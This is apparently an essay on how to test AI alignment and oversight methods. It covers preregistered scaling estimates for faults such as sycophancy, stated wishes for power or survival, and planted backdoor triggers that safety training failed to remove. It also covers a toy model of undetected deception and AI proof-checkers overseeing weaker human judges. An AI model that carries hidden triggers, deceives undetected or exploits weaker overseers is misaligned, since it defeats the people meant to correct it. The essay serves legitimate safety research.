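B(N) = aN^α

Suppose the effort needed to bring some fault below a fixed rate is B(N) = aN^α, where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants to estimate. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For example, if α is 0.60, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much effort, since 10^0.60 ≈ 4.

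Canale preregistered two studies, publishing the planned analysis and the rules for interpreting it before examining the results. Each estimate of α came with a range of plausible values. Under the rules, a range entirely below 0.9 would mean that scale helps, one entirely above 1.1 that the problem grows faster than the model, and one entirely between 0.9 and 1.1 that the effort grows at about the same rate as the model. Any other range would count as undetermined.

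| Fault | Size of models (parameters) | Estimated α | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that altered text can fool | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | Scale helps |
| False answers to questions about common misconceptions | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | Scale helps |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | Scale helps |
| Agreement with whatever view the user states | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | Undetermined |
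| A planted response to a secret trigger | 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 if the trainer knows the trigger; otherwise not measurable | Undetermined |

The fourth fault shows why it helps to fix the rules beforehand. An optimist could have cited the estimate of 0.89 because it is below 1, and a pessimist could have cited the largest model, which needed far more correction than the trend predicted. Under the registered rule, the result was undetermined. Canale had trained the largest model only once, so two more runs followed, reported as a departure from the plan. Both fitted the trend, which suggests that the first run was a fluke. The new estimate was 0.83, and the verdict was still undetermined.

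Canale also tested the spam filter's trend by fitting a line without the largest model. The line predicted that model's cost within the stated margin of error.

The favourable verdicts deserve somewhat less weight. The target was a false-answer rate of 10%, and before any correction the rate was 12% for large models and 53% for the smallest, so the large models had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the estimate rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. The unfavourable result of the trigger experiment also deserves less weight. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove the response at four of five model sizes, but Canale had stored the response in a frozen part of the model that the training couldn't edit, which may have made it unusually hard to remove.

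Canale's paper also draws conclusions from a toy model. In it, every correction permanently uses up some of an AI model's capability, and nobody ever detects deception, which grows faster than any other fault. The AI model's true alignment therefore gets worse in every scenario, even when scale helps with the other faults. But this result depends on numbers that Canale chose for illustration. If deception grew more slowly than the fastest detected fault, true alignment would instead improve towards 100%. Canale's measurements did not test whether corrections use up capability or accumulate, and the paper makes no forecast about commercial models.

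One theorem in the paper is more useful in practice. If the total effort is a sum of several such formulas with different values of α, a trend fitted to small models will underestimate the effort for large ones. Suppose the total is 100n^0.5 + n^1.5, where n is a model's size relative to the smallest one. Between n = 1 and n = 10, the total grows as if α were about 0.54. Extending that trend to n = 1,000 gives roughly 4,100, but the true figure is about 34,800.

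Under that assumption, favourable trends from small models are too optimistic. Faults that disappear in large models would have the opposite effect. For false answers, Canale's data lean towards the pessimistic case, as α rose from −0.05 to 0.63 when Canale left out models below 7 billion parameters. But Canale did not preregister that analysis, and its margin of error was wide.

### Overseers who really are weaker

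For most of the history of these methods, researchers had to simulate an overseer who knows less than the AI, but in parts of mathematics they no longer need to. In a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

Some recent work comes close to testing oversight under these conditions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI proof checker that found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers OpenAI had released on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions survived. This is much like a debate with one critic, since the experts could check a specific objection instead of searching the whole proof. But we can't tell from a collection of successes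 how often such a tool misses errors or raises false alarms.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) compares an AI critic with human referees on research problems. The critic accepted one incorrect solution, which relied on a technical claim not proved in the references it cited, and repeatedly rejected another that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a critic with no memory of them rejected all of those solutions.

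In October 2026, thirty experts graded AI solutions to ten research problems for First Proof (2026), and the best system solved nine. These problems already had human solutions, so the overseers still had an advantage.

None of this work tests whether a method such as debate makes weaker judges more accurate. Machine-checked proofs would make such a test possible. Two AI systems could debate which of two incompatible statements is true before mathematicians who can't settle the question themselves. The researchers would know the right answer from a hidden formal proof, so they would escape the extrapolator's circle for that question without needing the judges to be able to find the answer.

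They would still have to inspect the formal statements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means, and describes a project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition. Mathematics may also be an unusually easy subject for debate, since a critic can often point to a single false step. In that respect, a failure there would be more informative than a success. But long proofs may be harder to debate than most material, because they leave plenty of room for obfuscated arguments.

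Another way to study problems beyond human ability is to generate them. *Synthetic scalable oversight* proposes replacing real arguments with large random networks of connected claims. A program creates each network, so the right answers are known however large the network is. The agents that work on these networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, so experiments take very little compute. But the networks have to resemble real arguments, which the paper describes as the most important and hardest part of the work. This requirement brings back the extrapolator's circle. The paper proposes a test that connects the trained agents to real language models, but it has not yet been run for mathematics.

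### A short protocol

Supporters and critics of a method could agree on four steps:

1. Before the experiment, list the differences between the toy and the target that could change the result, and state whether each makes success more or less likely. If nobody can give a direction, discount successes and failures alike.
2. Write down s and f, the conditions for a fair attempt, and what each possible result would change. Include a range of results that would leave the question undecided.
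3. Run the same controls whichever way the result comes out. If a method succeeds, check whether an irrelevant or random substitute succeeds too. If it fails, check whether a harmless change of similar size also makes it fail. Repeat the experiment in a different environment, since *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training could reduce or increase harmful behaviour depending on how researchers designed the test.
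4. Keep a larger model out of development, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-4, and predict the results on it before running the test. Try some of the methods that failed on the small model as well as those that succeeded.
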